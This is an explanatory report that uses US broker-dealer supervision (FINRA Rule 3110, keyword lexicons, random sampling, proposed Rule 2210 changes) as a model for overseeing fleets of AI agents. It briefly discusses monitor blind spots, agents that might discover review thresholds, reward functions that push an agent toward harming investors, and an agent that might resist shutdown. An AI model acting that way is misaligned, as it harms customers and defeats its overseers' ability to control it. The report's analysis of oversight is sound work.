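# Risk-based supervision of brokers as a model for overseeing AI agents

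## How brokerage firms supervise staff, and why this is compared with overseeing AI agents

A brokerage firm, or broker-dealer, is a company that trades securities such as shares and bonds for customers or for itself. In the United States, these firms must register with the government and supervise the people who work for them. Their supervisory system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. A firm can meet this standard without reading every message its staff send or examining every trade in detail, provided it looks hardest where violations are most likely or would do the most harm. The industry calls this risk-based review. Organisations that use AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human involvement, face a similar problem, and some lawyers, regulators and researchers have started to ask how much of the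 brokerage approach could apply to them.

### The people and bodies involved

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US government's securities regulator, leaves much of the daily oversight of brokerage firms to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds. FINRA draws its authority from the SEC but is not technically part of the government, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Self-regulatory bodies like FINRA can investigate their members, fine them and shut them out of the market, and the Cato Institute (2026) describes participation in FINRA as practically indispensable for most firms.

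A registered representative, or broker, is an employee or contractor who deals with a brokerage firm's customers. A principal supervises the broker. Principals hold a supervisor's licence, and the firm makes each one responsible for particular staff or a particular line of business. The firm sets out this arrangement in its written supervisory procedures. According to FINRA's *Supervision*, a plain summary of the rules, these procedures should describe who carries out each review, what the reviewer does, how often, and how the firm records it. FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, usually cited as Rule 3110, sets the underlying requirements.

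### One email and one trade

Suppose a broker, Dana, emails a retired customer to recommend shares in a small drug company, and the customer agrees to buy $40,000 worth.

The firm's mail system sends the email and archives a copy, because SEC rules require firms to preserve business communications. Surveillance software then scans the copy. If it contains a phrase from the firm's lexicon, such as "guaranteed" or "can't lose", the software creates an alert that someone must resolve. The firm may also review a random sample of messages. If Dana's email is neither flagged nor sampled, nobody else at the firm reads it unless a customer complaint, an inspection or a FINRA request leads someone to retrieve it from the archive.

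If the software flags an email, the email joins a queue for review. A principal remains responsible for the review but may delegate the reading, so the first reader may be a junior analyst with no licence. Whoever reviews the email must leave a record of the review, and just opening the message does not count.

The trade is reviewed in a similar way. The firm's systems record the order, who placed it and when. Software checks the purchase against patterns the firm has chosen to flag, such as a position too large for the account or a burst of buying in one obscure stock across several of Dana's customers. The principal must review the firm's transactions and document the review in writing, but under a risk-based system need not examine each one in detail. The principal might only glance at a routine purchase on a daily list, but would call Dana about an unusual one. If Dana had bought the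 same shares for a personal account just before the company announced good news, the firm would have had to investigate possible insider trading.

### Too much to read

A principal is therefore responsible for a great deal that he or she has never read. In a modest hypothetical case, a principal supervises 40 brokers who each send 60 emails a day. Reading every email, at one minute each, would take 40 hours a day, and the principal would still have trades to review.

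Reviewing everything is even harder with AI agents. One engineer in charge of 200 agents, each logging 300 actions an hour, would have a thousand actions to read every minute. The engineer could hire help, but paying people to read everything the agents did would cancel most of the benefit of using them, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that complete monitoring of any agent, human or artificial, is rarely if ever possible, because it is too expensive or requires skill that the person delegating lacks.

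Kolt's argument comes from the economics and law of delegation, where a "principal" is whoever hands over a task and an "agent" is whoever takes it on. In a brokerage firm, however, a principal is a licensed supervisor, who is usually an employee and so also an agent in the economists' sense. From here on, "principal" has only its brokerage meaning.

### The comparison, part by part

| In a brokerage firm | With AI agents | What both do |
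|---|---|---|
| The firm | The deployer, the organisation that puts the agents to work | Answers for everything done in its name |
| The principal | The overseer, a person or team in charge of a fleet (many agents working at once for one organisation) | Reviews a part, intervenes when something looks wrong |
| The broker | The AI agent | Carries out tasks with some discretion |
| A message or trade | A logged action, such as a web request, a file edit or a payment | Gives a reviewer something to examine |
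| Written supervisory procedures | An oversight policy | Fixes who reviews what, how often and with what record |

The last row is the closest match, since most of its practices for AI agents would be familiar to a brokerage compliance officer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that deployers set the maximum review load each reviewer can sustain, by risk level and time period, and pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the queue grows. Automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible or unusual. The paper also recommends inserting known-bad outputs into the approval queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

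The firm and the deployer are less alike. The firm has final responsibility for supervision and must look into a broker's character, reputation and employment history before registering them. The broker remains the same person after these checks, but a deployer often rents its agents' underlying model from a vendor, who can change it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents built on large language models, that the version a firm tested may not be the version now running.

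The principals who supervise a brokerage firm's staff hold licences. They may not supervise their own work or report to the people they supervise, with exceptions mainly for small firms and top executives. An engineer who oversees AI agents, by contrast, may need no licence and may well have built the agents.

Brokers and AI agents also go wrong in different ways, though how different is debatable. Kolt argues that human agents tend to do harm through disloyalty, as when an executive puts personal gain ahead of shareholders, whereas AI agents often do harm through incompetence, because their training didn't prepare them for a task. Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, likewise notes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. But he also lists badly designed reward functions among the risks, since they may lead an agent to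 pursue a goal that hurts investors. At least to the customer, that looks much more like disloyalty than a lack of knowledge.

AI agents could be easier to supervise than people because a developer can build an agent to record its activities automatically and in detail, whereas Dana can say something improper over lunch and leave no trace. However, Ren and colleagues point out that an order trail shows what an agent bought and when, but no longer shows why, and the agent's own explanation may not match the process that produced the trade. They identify ten kinds of record that a reviewer would want, including time-stamped inputs, the contents of the agent's memory and any human approvals, but found no study that captured everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They also cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best method identified the responsible agent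 in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. According to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), neither the SEC nor FINRA has stated whether a prompt to an AI system, or its output, is a record that a brokerage firm must keep.

### Three differences that could break the comparison

**Agents may be copies of one model.** Brokers differ in their habits, debts and scruples, so a principal who catches one cheating learns little about the others. But agents that run on the same model with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated errors. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats the variety of models in use as one factor in how AI agents affect a whole market, alongside how tightly the agents are linked and how visible they are to supervisors.

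When agents are copies of the same model, one bad action in a sample may expose a flaw across the whole fleet, and one repair may fix it everywhere. But a flaw that the review cannot recognise will go undetected in every copy. This risk grows if the deployer uses AI to review AI, since the reviewer may share the flaw. However, Ren and colleagues report that agents' decisions do not reliably repeat even on identical inputs, so one clean result is weak evidence that the rest are clean.

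AI agents act faster than brokers and in greater volume. Much of a principal's review happens after the event, which is tolerable when a bad recommendation reaches one customer on Monday, the principal sees it on Tuesday and the firm can compensate the customer. An agent could repeat the error thousands of times overnight, and switching it off would not undo a payment or unsend a message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions, so people have to assess agents while they run. If that is right, sampling past work is the wrong brokerage practice to copy, although ranking activity by risk might still work.

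Light sampling of brokers works partly by deterrence, but no one can fine an AI agent or bar it from the industry. Suppose a broker would gain *G* from a violation, reviewers would catch it with probability *p*, and the broker would then lose *L*. For a broker who weighs only the money, the violation is worth committing when *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the broker has a 2 per cent chance of getting caught and losing a career worth $2 million, the expected loss is $40,000, which is enough to deter a $10,000 fraud.

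*L* has no obvious counterpart for an AI agent. Kolt argues that agents do not by default value money, liberty or a good name, and that building such concerns into them could backfire: an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its own freedom might resist shutdown. Checking a 2 per cent sample of an agent's actions is therefore useful mainly for the problems it finds. Penalties can still apply to the company and the people behind the agent, and a deployer can retrain or restrict an agent in ways no firm could attempt with Dana, but these remedies start only once somebody has noticed the problem.

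### Who has made the comparison

Quite a few people in finance have compared supervising brokers with overseeing AI agents. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA holds that its rules are technology neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. A quarter of its member firms now report using it, the article adds, twice the share of a year earlier. The law firm Snell & Wilmer thinks the distinction between software and supervised personnel is starting to become less clear. *Control 2.12*, an unofficial guide for practitioners, applies Rule 3110 to AI agents through sampling protocols and human review of their output.

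*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes Rule 3110 as covering a firm's "associated persons and systems", but the rule's general duty mentions only associated persons. The paper's remedy is also quite unlike a principal's review, because a proof checker would have to clear every action, not just a sample, before the agent could carry it out. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that the categories of US securities regulation themselves assume that humans do the work under human supervision. He calls on Congress to act.

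Outside finance, few writers, if any, have proposed that organisations supervise AI agents as brokerage firms supervise brokers. The much-discussed idea of a "FINRA for AI" would instead create an industry-funded body under government supervision, like FINRA, to set standards for AI developers and test their models. A contributor to Lawfare proposed this in April 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a version in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed Hassabis's version. These plans do not cover how a company that uses AI agents should monitor them from day to day.

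*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) may be the closest parallel to broker supervision outside finance. It is about checking that people still understand research done largely by AI. Auditors would have a fixed budget and choose most cases by importance, novelty or signs of missing human review, but they would pick some at random so that trends can still be measured. Brokerage firms choose which emails to review in a similar way.

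Some legal scholars are wary of applying rules for supervising people directly to AI agents. Kolt concludes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents. Desai (2026) objects to imposing rules made for humans on software at all, and argues that modern software engineering already addresses several of the concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. On this view, a deployer should spend less effort reviewing what an agent did and more limiting what it can do.

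### What kinds of evidence bear on it

The direct test would be to have organisations supervise fleets of AI agents the way brokerage firms supervise staff, and count the problems they miss. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. Rule texts and court or agency decisions establish what a firm must do and when a supervisor is to blame, but a firm can meet every requirement and still miss a fraud. Enforcement settlements describe how review failed at particular firms, often in useful detail, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails, because regulators choose which cases to bring and firms usually settle without admitting the findings.

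Statistical studies of brokers cover large numbers of people and can show whether past misconduct predicts future misconduct, which is the assumption behind watching some brokers more closely than others. But these studies can count only the misconduct that somebody discovered and recorded. Sampling theory, which does not rely on such records, gives the exact chance that a random sample of a given size will include at least one bad item, though the reviewer may still fail to recognise the item as bad.

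On the AI side, official guidance shows what regulators expect of firms, but not whether those practices work. Experiments can measure how agents and their reviewers perform, though usually on artificial tasks with far less at stake than a customer's savings. Incidents involve real systems and consequences, but the public hears mostly about those a company detected and disclosed.

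## From reviewing everything to reviewing by risk: what the rules say

Before 1998, a principal at a US brokerage firm had to review all of the brokers' correspondence about soliciting or carrying out securities transactions. That was feasible when correspondence meant letters, but email made it impractical. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, therefore loosened its supervision rule to let firms write their own procedures for deciding which correspondence to review. The change was originally due to take effect on February 15, 1998, but FINRA's amendment history for the rule lists later postponements.

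FINRA's Rule 3110 replaced NASD's supervision rules, and the corresponding rules of the New York Stock Exchange, on December 1, 2014. Most of what it says about risk-based review of messages comes from earlier guidance, which FINRA wrote into the rule (*Regulatory Notice 14-10*, 2014). NASD had required heightened supervision of managers who also sold securities once their revenue passed a set level. Rule 3110 replaced that threshold with a general ban on supervising one's own work.

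### A supervisor for every broker

Paragraph (a) of Rule 3110 covers the supervisory system as a whole and gives the firm final responsibility for supervision. The firm must designate a principal for each type of business it does and assign every broker to a particular supervisor. It must make reasonable efforts to check that its supervisors have the experience or training for the job. Every broker and principal must attend a compliance meeting or interview at least once a year.

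These duties apply whatever the risk. A firm may decide that a broker who sells only plain index funds needs little scrutiny, but it must still assign that broker a supervisor. A deployer that followed the same principle would assign a responsible person to each AI agent, however routine its work, before deciding which agents to watch closely.

Paragraph (b) requires the firm to have written supervisory procedures and enforce them. Brokers must receive the parts relevant to them, but FINRA lets a firm restrict its surveillance settings to supervisors. Dana, the broker in the earlier example, may know that the firm scans email without knowing which phrases trigger an alert. A deployer could also keep its review thresholds from its agents, though an agent that can search the company's files might come across them.

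### Every trade, but not in detail

Paragraph (b)(2) requires a principal to review "all transactions" in the firm's securities and investment banking business. Supplementary paragraph .05 lets a firm meet this duty with a risk-based system, as long as the system gives the firm enough information to focus on "the areas that pose the greatest numbers and risks of violation".

The rule still contains the word "all," but it no longer means that a person studies each trade. If a firm uses software to select trades for closer review, FINRA requires a principal to review the software's parameters and document that review. The software checks every trade, and the principal checks the settings and whatever the software flags. This works only if the firm has data on every trade, so .05 reduces reading time but doesn't justify keeping thinner records.

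Firms have less discretion over suspected insider trading and market manipulation. Paragraph (d) requires them to have a process for spotting such trades, including those in the accounts of brokers' spouses and dependent children. Firms can choose how to look for these trades, but they must promptly investigate any they find, however small. A firm that does investment banking must also send FINRA a quarterly report of the investigations it has opened, and must report a confirmed violation within five business days of completing the investigation.

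### Which messages a firm must review

Paragraph (b)(4) requires firms to check letters and emails to and from the public for customer complaints, customers' instructions, anything to do with customers' money or securities, and any subject that other securities rules require firms to review. Firms must check internal messages only for the last of these. Paragraph (b)(5) requires firms to capture, acknowledge and respond to every written complaint. FINRA left out spoken complaints because they are hard to capture and people may disagree about what the customer said.

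Outside these subjects, .06 leaves each firm to decide how much more to review, using risk-based principles. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before it goes out must instead train its staff in its correspondence procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to make sure staff follow the procedures.

The firm's own procedures largely determine whether anyone reads Dana's email recommending shares in a drug company, because the email isn't a complaint or an instruction. If the firm lets such emails go out unread, it must at least teach Dana beforehand what brokers may not promise and check afterwards that she learned it.

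Even a short list of subjects that must be reviewed requires a very broad search, because a firm can't find the complaints in its email without some way of searching all of it. In practice, software does much of this searching. The rule has reduced what people must read far more than what the firm must screen.

### What counts as a review

Under .07, the record of a review must identify the message, the reviewer, the date and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory issue. Under .08, a principal who delegates the reading stays responsible for it and must take reasonable steps to ensure the delegate does it properly.

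Notice 14-10 adds two points about software, one lenient toward firms and one strict. Under the lenient one, when software scans a message and does not select it for further review, the firm can satisfy .07 if the software electronically records that it reviewed the message. A program that checks Dana's email against a list of phrases and finds none of them has therefore reviewed it, provided it keeps a record, while a supervisor who only opens and closes the email has not.

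When a firm says it "reviewed" a million emails, people may therefore have read very few of them. That isn't necessarily a failing, but anyone who borrows the practice for AI agents would do well to count the actions that software scanned separately from those that a person examined. Otherwise a dashboard could show that every action was reviewed when no person had looked at any of them.

The second point makes the generosity less risky. FINRA treats the use of surveillance software as the supervisor's own direct supervision, even when a delegate operates it. The supervisor is responsible if flaws in the software's criteria mean the system is not reasonably designed. Firms must also understand the limits of their tools and consider what further review they need to do as a result, a point FINRA took from its earlier Notice 07-59. Suppose a firm's software flags only purchases above $50,000.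 It will never flag Dana's $40,000 sale to a customer, even if the customer spent most of their savings on it. The principal can't defend missing the sale by saying that no alert appeared, because the principal is responsible for the threshold.

This arrangement works best when a principal can read the criteria. An experienced principal can often look at a word list or a dollar threshold and see what it would miss. If a language model decides which messages look suspicious, its written instructions are only part of the criteria, and the rest lies in the model's training. The principal would have to test the model to find out what it misses.

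### How much one supervisor can cover

Rule 3110 sets no maximum number of brokers per principal, whereas *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping the workload of each person who oversees AI agents. The rule's closest equivalent to such a cap is a presumption about offices.

A branch counts as an "office of supervisory jurisdiction" if it carries out certain activities, such as approving new accounts, holding customers' funds or supervising other branches. Each of these offices needs a principal who is on site on a regular and routine basis. Under .03, the general presumption is that one person will not fill this role at more than one office.

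A firm can depart from the presumption, but it must consider whether the principal has the experience, capacity and time to cover each office, whether the principal also sells securities, and whether the offices are close enough together for regular visits. It must also consider the size and complexity of the business at each office and the disciplinary history of the people who work there. The firm has to document why it thinks the arrangement is reasonable and can expect scrutiny of that decision.

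Physical presence has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, but the question about capacity and time is easy to apply to them. The burden of explanation is also worth copying. A company that put one engineer in charge of several fleets would have to write down why it believed the engineer could cope. However, .03 is a weak limit even for brokers, because it counts offices and not people. One principal could supervise 10 or 100 brokers in a single office without triggering it.

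### Inspecting offices from a distance

Firms must also inspect offices of supervisory jurisdiction at least once a year and most other branches at least every three years. They must inspect "non-branch locations", which can include a broker's home, on a regular schedule, presumed to be at least every three years. Inspectors may not work at the location or report to anyone who does, unless the firm's size or business model makes this separation impossible.

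The inspection report must cover the firm's controls over activities such as payments from a customer's account to someone else and changes to a customer's address. For both, the firm needs a documented way to confirm or follow up with the customer. Reading more of the broker's email would be a poor substitute, because a broker who was diverting money would be unlikely to mention it there.

FINRA let firms carry out their 2020 and 2021 inspections remotely because of the pandemic. In November 2023 the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Supplementary Material .18* (2023) added a voluntary three-year pilot of remote inspections to Rule 3110. The pilot began in mid-2024 and is due to end on June 30, 2027. According to Shaw's *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (2026), FINRA is comfortable enough with the results to seek a permanent policy. In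 June 2026 FINRA's board approved a proposal to make remote inspections permanent and another to lengthen the presumed interval between inspections of non-branch locations. FINRA (2026) says both would cut unnecessary costs while continuing to protect investors, and that data from the pilot informed the proposal on remote inspections.

Lawyers who represent investors are uneasy about remote inspections. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA, 2025) expressed "strong concerns" about them a year before the board's vote. Michael Bixby, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Make Remote Inspections Permanent* (2026), said the change "creates a huge gap in supervision", especially for people who work from small remote offices.

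Rule 3110 gives this objection some support. Under .12, firms must be "especially diligent" about non-branch locations where brokers do securities business, yet FINRA now proposes less frequent inspections of these locations. Comparing what remote and on-site inspections find at similar offices would help settle the matter. The same doubt applies to AI agents whenever an overseer relies on logs, because even a close review of records can miss what was never recorded.

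FINRA had not filed the proposal by June, despite the headline in ThinkAdvisor. In its policy agenda of October 12, 2026, FINRA was still preparing to file in the last quarter of the year. In late November, the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page listed no such filing among its latest entries, which went back to mid-October. The SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide on a proposal, so a full-length review would now run past the end of the pilot.

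### Mass communications and the volume of AI-written text

The main material that firms must still approve in advance is advertising and other mass communication. FINRA's Rule 2210 treats a written message to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days as correspondence, which a firm can supervise by risk. A message to more than 25 is a "retail communication", and a principal must normally approve it before use. Dana can email one customer about the drug company without anyone's approval if the firm's procedures allow it, but a principal would normally have to approve the same text before it went to 26 customers in a month. The exceptions include posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services.

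In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed to end this general requirement. Each firm would decide in its written procedures which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. A firm that did not review them all in advance would have to provide and document training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up, much as .06 already requires for correspondence. Firms could still approve everything in advance if they found that cheaper or more suitable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers the proposal one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the review and supervision of brokerage communications.

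FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider:

- how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm or broker is with it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared or endorsed the message
- whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products
- whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company
- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person
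- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and method of distribution
- any history of problems with the firm's or broker's communications

FINRA's reasoning is partly about social media. The current rule treats "static" posts more strictly than "interactive" ones, but most posts now invite replies, and a paid influencer with no financial training may be a risk in either format.

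A chatbot's messages may be correspondence or retail communications, depending on how widely they go out and what they contain, so a firm may not know which standard applied to the chatbot's first answer until a 26th customer has received much the same one. The speed and volume of AI-generated text make this harder to manage. FINRA also reports a complaint that requiring a principal to approve each item is poorly suited to extensive use of AI for review.

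Under the proposal, firms would remain responsible for every communication, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and the ban on false or misleading statements would not change. FINRA accepts that the proposal may reduce oversight of some communications but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections".

### How well did full review work?

The notice includes figures that are relevant to that prediction. Firms file some of their retail communications with FINRA, whose staff check them against the rules. A principal must approve each one before filing, so the results of these checks give a rough idea of what gets through when a person approves everything.

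| Retail communications filed, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| – of which from firms in their first year of filing | 1,295 | 69% |
| – of which fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

About one in ten of the communications filed after use was noncompliant even though a principal had approved it. That is a poor record for full review, although the figures don't separate trivial faults from serious ones, and filed communications are not a random sample of what firms send. The figures also don't show how many bad drafts principals stopped or corrected. Without that number, nobody can say how much protection investors would lose if principals read fewer drafts.

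The figures support paying more attention to some firms. New firms supplied 29 per cent of the communications filed before use but about four-fifths of the noncompliant ones. Without them, the noncompliance rate for these filings falls from 24 per cent to roughly 6 per cent. FINRA therefore wants to start a new firm's one-year period of advance filing at its first filing. Many new firms file nothing for months, which uses up part of the year.

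FINRA's case for relaxing the rule on fund rankings and comparisons is weaker. Firms must now file these at least ten business days before use and wait for any changes FINRA requires. Under the proposal, they could publish first and file within ten business days. FINRA calls the 13 per cent noncompliance rate for these filings relatively low, compared with 24 per cent for all communications filed before use. But new firms inflate the 24 per cent figure, and 13 per cent is higher than the 10 per cent for communications already filed after use. FINRA concedes that investors might act on misleading material before anyone corrects it, and in 2025 its staff took an average of 15 business days to review communications filed after use.

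### What commenters said about Notice 26-14

Comments closed on September 11, 2026. FINRA was still reviewing them in October and plans to file a proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, so a decision may not come until early 2028. Until then, principals must keep approving retail communications in advance. The SEC approved a change to Rule 2210 in October 2026, but that was a separate proposal about projections of investment performance.

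Several commenters liked the general idea but doubted that firms could apply it as written. Mannello, who has experience reviewing communications, supported it in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, arguing that the current rule often requires the same level of review regardless of risk. The International Council for Derivative Trading, or ICFDT (2026), also supported risk-based review but argued that firms could not apply the factor about a preparer's qualifications. A supervisor can see whether a message contains performance data, but often has only an influencer's word for their expertise. ICFDT predicts that firms will copy the factor into their procedures and then ignore it. ICFDT acknowledges that it issues professional credentials and would gain from a rule that gave them weight, but the difficulty still seems real.

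For AI-generated messages, ICFDT recommends that the qualifications test apply to the person who validated the output or supervised its validation, and that firms record who that was. It warns that firms will otherwise apply the test to "whoever pressed the button".

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, Gupta (2026), a data scientist writing in a personal capacity, argues that firms should supervise the models that draft messages, as banks already do with models whose errors could be costly. Gupta considers reviewing a message a reasonable control when a person wrote it, but calls reviewing any one message "theater" when a model drafts ten thousand. Firms would test a model before use against the things Rule 2210 prohibits, monitor its output for the same faults, and have people independent of the business using the model challenge its results. A person would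 still review high-risk messages, and firms would sample the rest.

Notice 14-10 already makes a principal responsible for the settings of surveillance software, and Gupta would extend similar scrutiny to the software that writes the messages. The approach suits many agents that share one model, but a test suite covers only the faults somebody thought to include, which is presumably why Gupta keeps the monitoring and the sampling.

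In *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins asked whether a firm whose broker produces a large volume of podcasts, videos or AI-generated posts must review every one to decide how risky it is, or may rely on a documented sampling method. He also asked how FINRA would judge whether a sample was adequate. Some of the eight factors, such as the medium and the broker's history, are known before review. Others, such as whether a post makes a recommendation, depend on its content, so a firm that wants to skip the low-risk posts may have to examine them all first. Software could do that initial sorting, as Notice 14-10 allows for correspondence, but the 2026 proposal does not resolve Collins's question about sampling.

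## How firms choose which messages to read: word lists and random samples

FINRA has faced a question like Collins's before, about email. Once firms no longer had to review every message about securities transactions, they needed to know which ones to read. NASD and the New York Stock Exchange drafted an answer in *Notice to Members 07-30* (2007). The final version, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), differed little from the draft. It is guidance, not a rule, so it creates no new duties.

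The notice covers two main ways of choosing messages. A firm can read those that match its word list, or it can read a random sample. Either way, the firm must first capture the messages, and someone must then read the chosen ones, escalate any problems and record the result.

### Capturing the messages

FINRA bases the duty to supervise a message on its content and audience, whatever technology carries it. In 2007 it disagreed with the National Association of Independent Broker-Dealers, which wanted firms to decide by risk whether to supervise text messages at all, because surveillance systems generally could not capture them. FINRA expects firms to give staff a clear list of permitted channels and prohibit the rest. Firms should also consider blocking outside email on their networks and, if they do, test the block periodically.

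Global Relay (2026), a company that sells message archiving and surveillance software, found that 66 per cent of financial firms ban some communication channels, up from 41 per cent in 2025. The same policy would suit AI agents. A deployer could refuse them any tool whose use it can't log.

Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday, according to SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter to the SEC from the industry's main trade association. Firms used between three and more than 50 outside vendors to capture messages, and they spent between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage alone. The survey behind these figures was small and informal, and SIFMA has an interest in reporting large numbers because it wants the SEC to narrow the retention rules.

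SIFMA wants to limit the internal messages firms must keep to those passed between people, which would exclude anything a bot wrote. This would save storage, but a firm could then discard the messages its AI agents sent one another, and no later review could recover them.

Even firms that try to capture everything have gaps. Thomson Reuters reports a survey by Theta Lake, another vendor, in which 36 per cent of respondents cited surveillance gaps and 62 per cent had difficulty reconstructing conversations that moved between tools. Arroyave, commenting on Notice 26-14, argues that FINRA focuses too much on reviewing messages and too little on capturing them. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends watching for brokers who go quiet on an approved channel, since they may have moved the conversation elsewhere.

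### Building the word list

Many firms end every email with a disclaimer such as "the firm does not guarantee these results", so a word list that includes "guarantee" would needlessly flag them all. FINRA therefore suggests software that can leave disclaimers out of the search. Firms may also want to filter out spam and newsletters, but that is riskier. The software still searches the rest of an email after skipping its disclaimer, but if it discards a customer's complaint as spam, nobody will notice.

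The software then compares the remaining text with the lexicon. FINRA says the lexicon should suit the firm's size, business, customers and locations, and include industry jargon and foreign phrases where relevant. It should be broad enough to produce "a meaningful sample" of flagged messages. The firm should be able to add and delete phrases. The software should also search attachments and identify any that could bypass the lexicon.

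Firms should keep the word list confidential, because a broker who knew it could avoid the words on it. They should also check regularly that the list still works, even if a vendor supplies it. In its 2025 report, FINRA advises firms to frequently revise the keywords they use to catch brokers moving to unapproved channels.

FINRA accepts that a firm may decide not to read some of the messages its lexicon flags, provided it keeps its reasons with its procedures. For example, if the word "promise" had produced 3,000 alerts in a year and no violations, the firm might read only a few of that word's alerts in future. Without a written reason, a deliberate decision to skip some alerts would look the same as a backlog.

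### Drawing the random sample

No regulation sets a minimum percentage for random review. FINRA says only that the amount must be reasonable given factors such as the firm's size, business and customers. A firm can set a percentage for each person, or it can set one for each office or department and make sure the sample includes emails from everyone there. The percentages can differ, and someone with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher one.

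Hoyle (2026), in *Communications Audits*, says firms usually review 5 to 10 per cent of messages. Hoyle is a vice president at MirrorWeb, which sells software for reviewing all of a firm's messages. FINRA's guidance gives no figure to compare this with. In the earlier example of 40 brokers who each send 60 emails a day, a 5 per cent sample would be 120 emails a day, about three of them Dana's. Reading the sample at a minute per email would take two hours.

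FINRA still treats sampling as a normal method. In its 2025 report, it criticises firms for reviewing messages without "selecting adequate samples or using targeted key word searches", and for not reviewing messages in other languages in which they do business. But FINRA doesn't explain in the report what makes a sample adequate, and Collins was still asking that in 2026.

Firms must also decide how soon to review messages. FINRA tells them to consider how much less useful a review becomes as time passes, and suggests that a firm serving mainly retail customers may need more frequent reviews than one serving only institutions. By the same reasoning, a deployer would need to review the work of fast-acting agents much sooner than a principal reviews a broker's email.

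### What the reviewer does

Suppose Dana writes "this one can't lose" and the lexicon flags it. A junior analyst reads the conversation. If Dana was talking about a football match, the analyst closes the alert and records why. If Dana was talking about the drug company's shares, the analyst escalates the message to the principal, who might call Dana, correct the claim with the customer and order a closer review of Dana's other emails. FINRA recommends this kind of review when a specific concern arises.

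FINRA expects firms to tell reviewers what to look for, such as inside information, customer complaints, rumour-spreading and trading ahead of customers' orders. Reviewers must have enough training and experience for the job, and the firm should be able to show that they do. If a reviewer can't read the language of an email, someone other than its author or recipient must interpret it.

FINRA suggests that legal or compliance staff sometimes check reviewers' work by re-reading messages that supervisors have already cleared, for instance after problems at a branch or as part of a routine inspection. Firms should also monitor whether reviewers meet the procedures' requirements for how many messages they read, how often and how promptly.

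### Why the notice recommends using both

Lexicon searches miss some messages in predictable ways. In 2007, FINRA warned that they could not read encrypted or password-protected files, that a broker could hide text in an image, and that a determined broker could avoid the trigger words. Software can now read the text in many images, but encrypted and password-protected files are still a problem, and brokers can still avoid the trigger words because no firm can list every innocent phrase that two people might agree to use as a code.

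A random sample can catch violations that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't depend on what a message says. A reviewer who can't open an encrypted file can still see that Dana is sending locked files to a customer and ask why. But random samples tend to miss rare events, because one fraudulent email among thousands is no more likely to be picked than any other. A word list is more likely to catch that email, provided the email contains a listed word.

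The random sample can also show how many violations the lexicon misses. Suppose brokers send 50,000 emails in a month and the lexicon catches 20 violations. The firm then reads 2,500 of the unflagged emails, chosen at random, and finds one more. That rate suggests the lexicon missed about 20 violations that month, so it may be catching only half. An estimate based on a single find is very rough, but a firm that read only flagged messages would have no estimate. Likewise, a company that examined only the actions flagged by its AI monitoring software would not learn what the software missed.

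FINRA says firms "should consider" complementary methods, and should consider adding a random review if they lack confidence in their lexicon. Some commenters worried that small firms couldn't afford software for either method, and FINRA replied that firms could choose manual review or a mixture. FINRA also states that the notice is not a safe harbour, so following it doesn't automatically protect a firm, and regulators can still fine one that uses both methods badly.

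### Why most alerts are false

Most figures on false alerts come from companies that sell products to reduce them. A-Team Group interviewed senior staff at 16 firms on behalf of Saifr, which sells AI compliance tools. According to A-Team Insight's *New White Paper*, the firms' systems typically flagged less than 1 per cent of messages, but more than 90 per cent of those alerts were false, and some interviewees put the figure as high as 99 per cent. One large institution scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and flagged 0.1 per cent of them, or about 5,500. Reviewers and managers reported spending 40 to 60 per cent of their time on false alerts.

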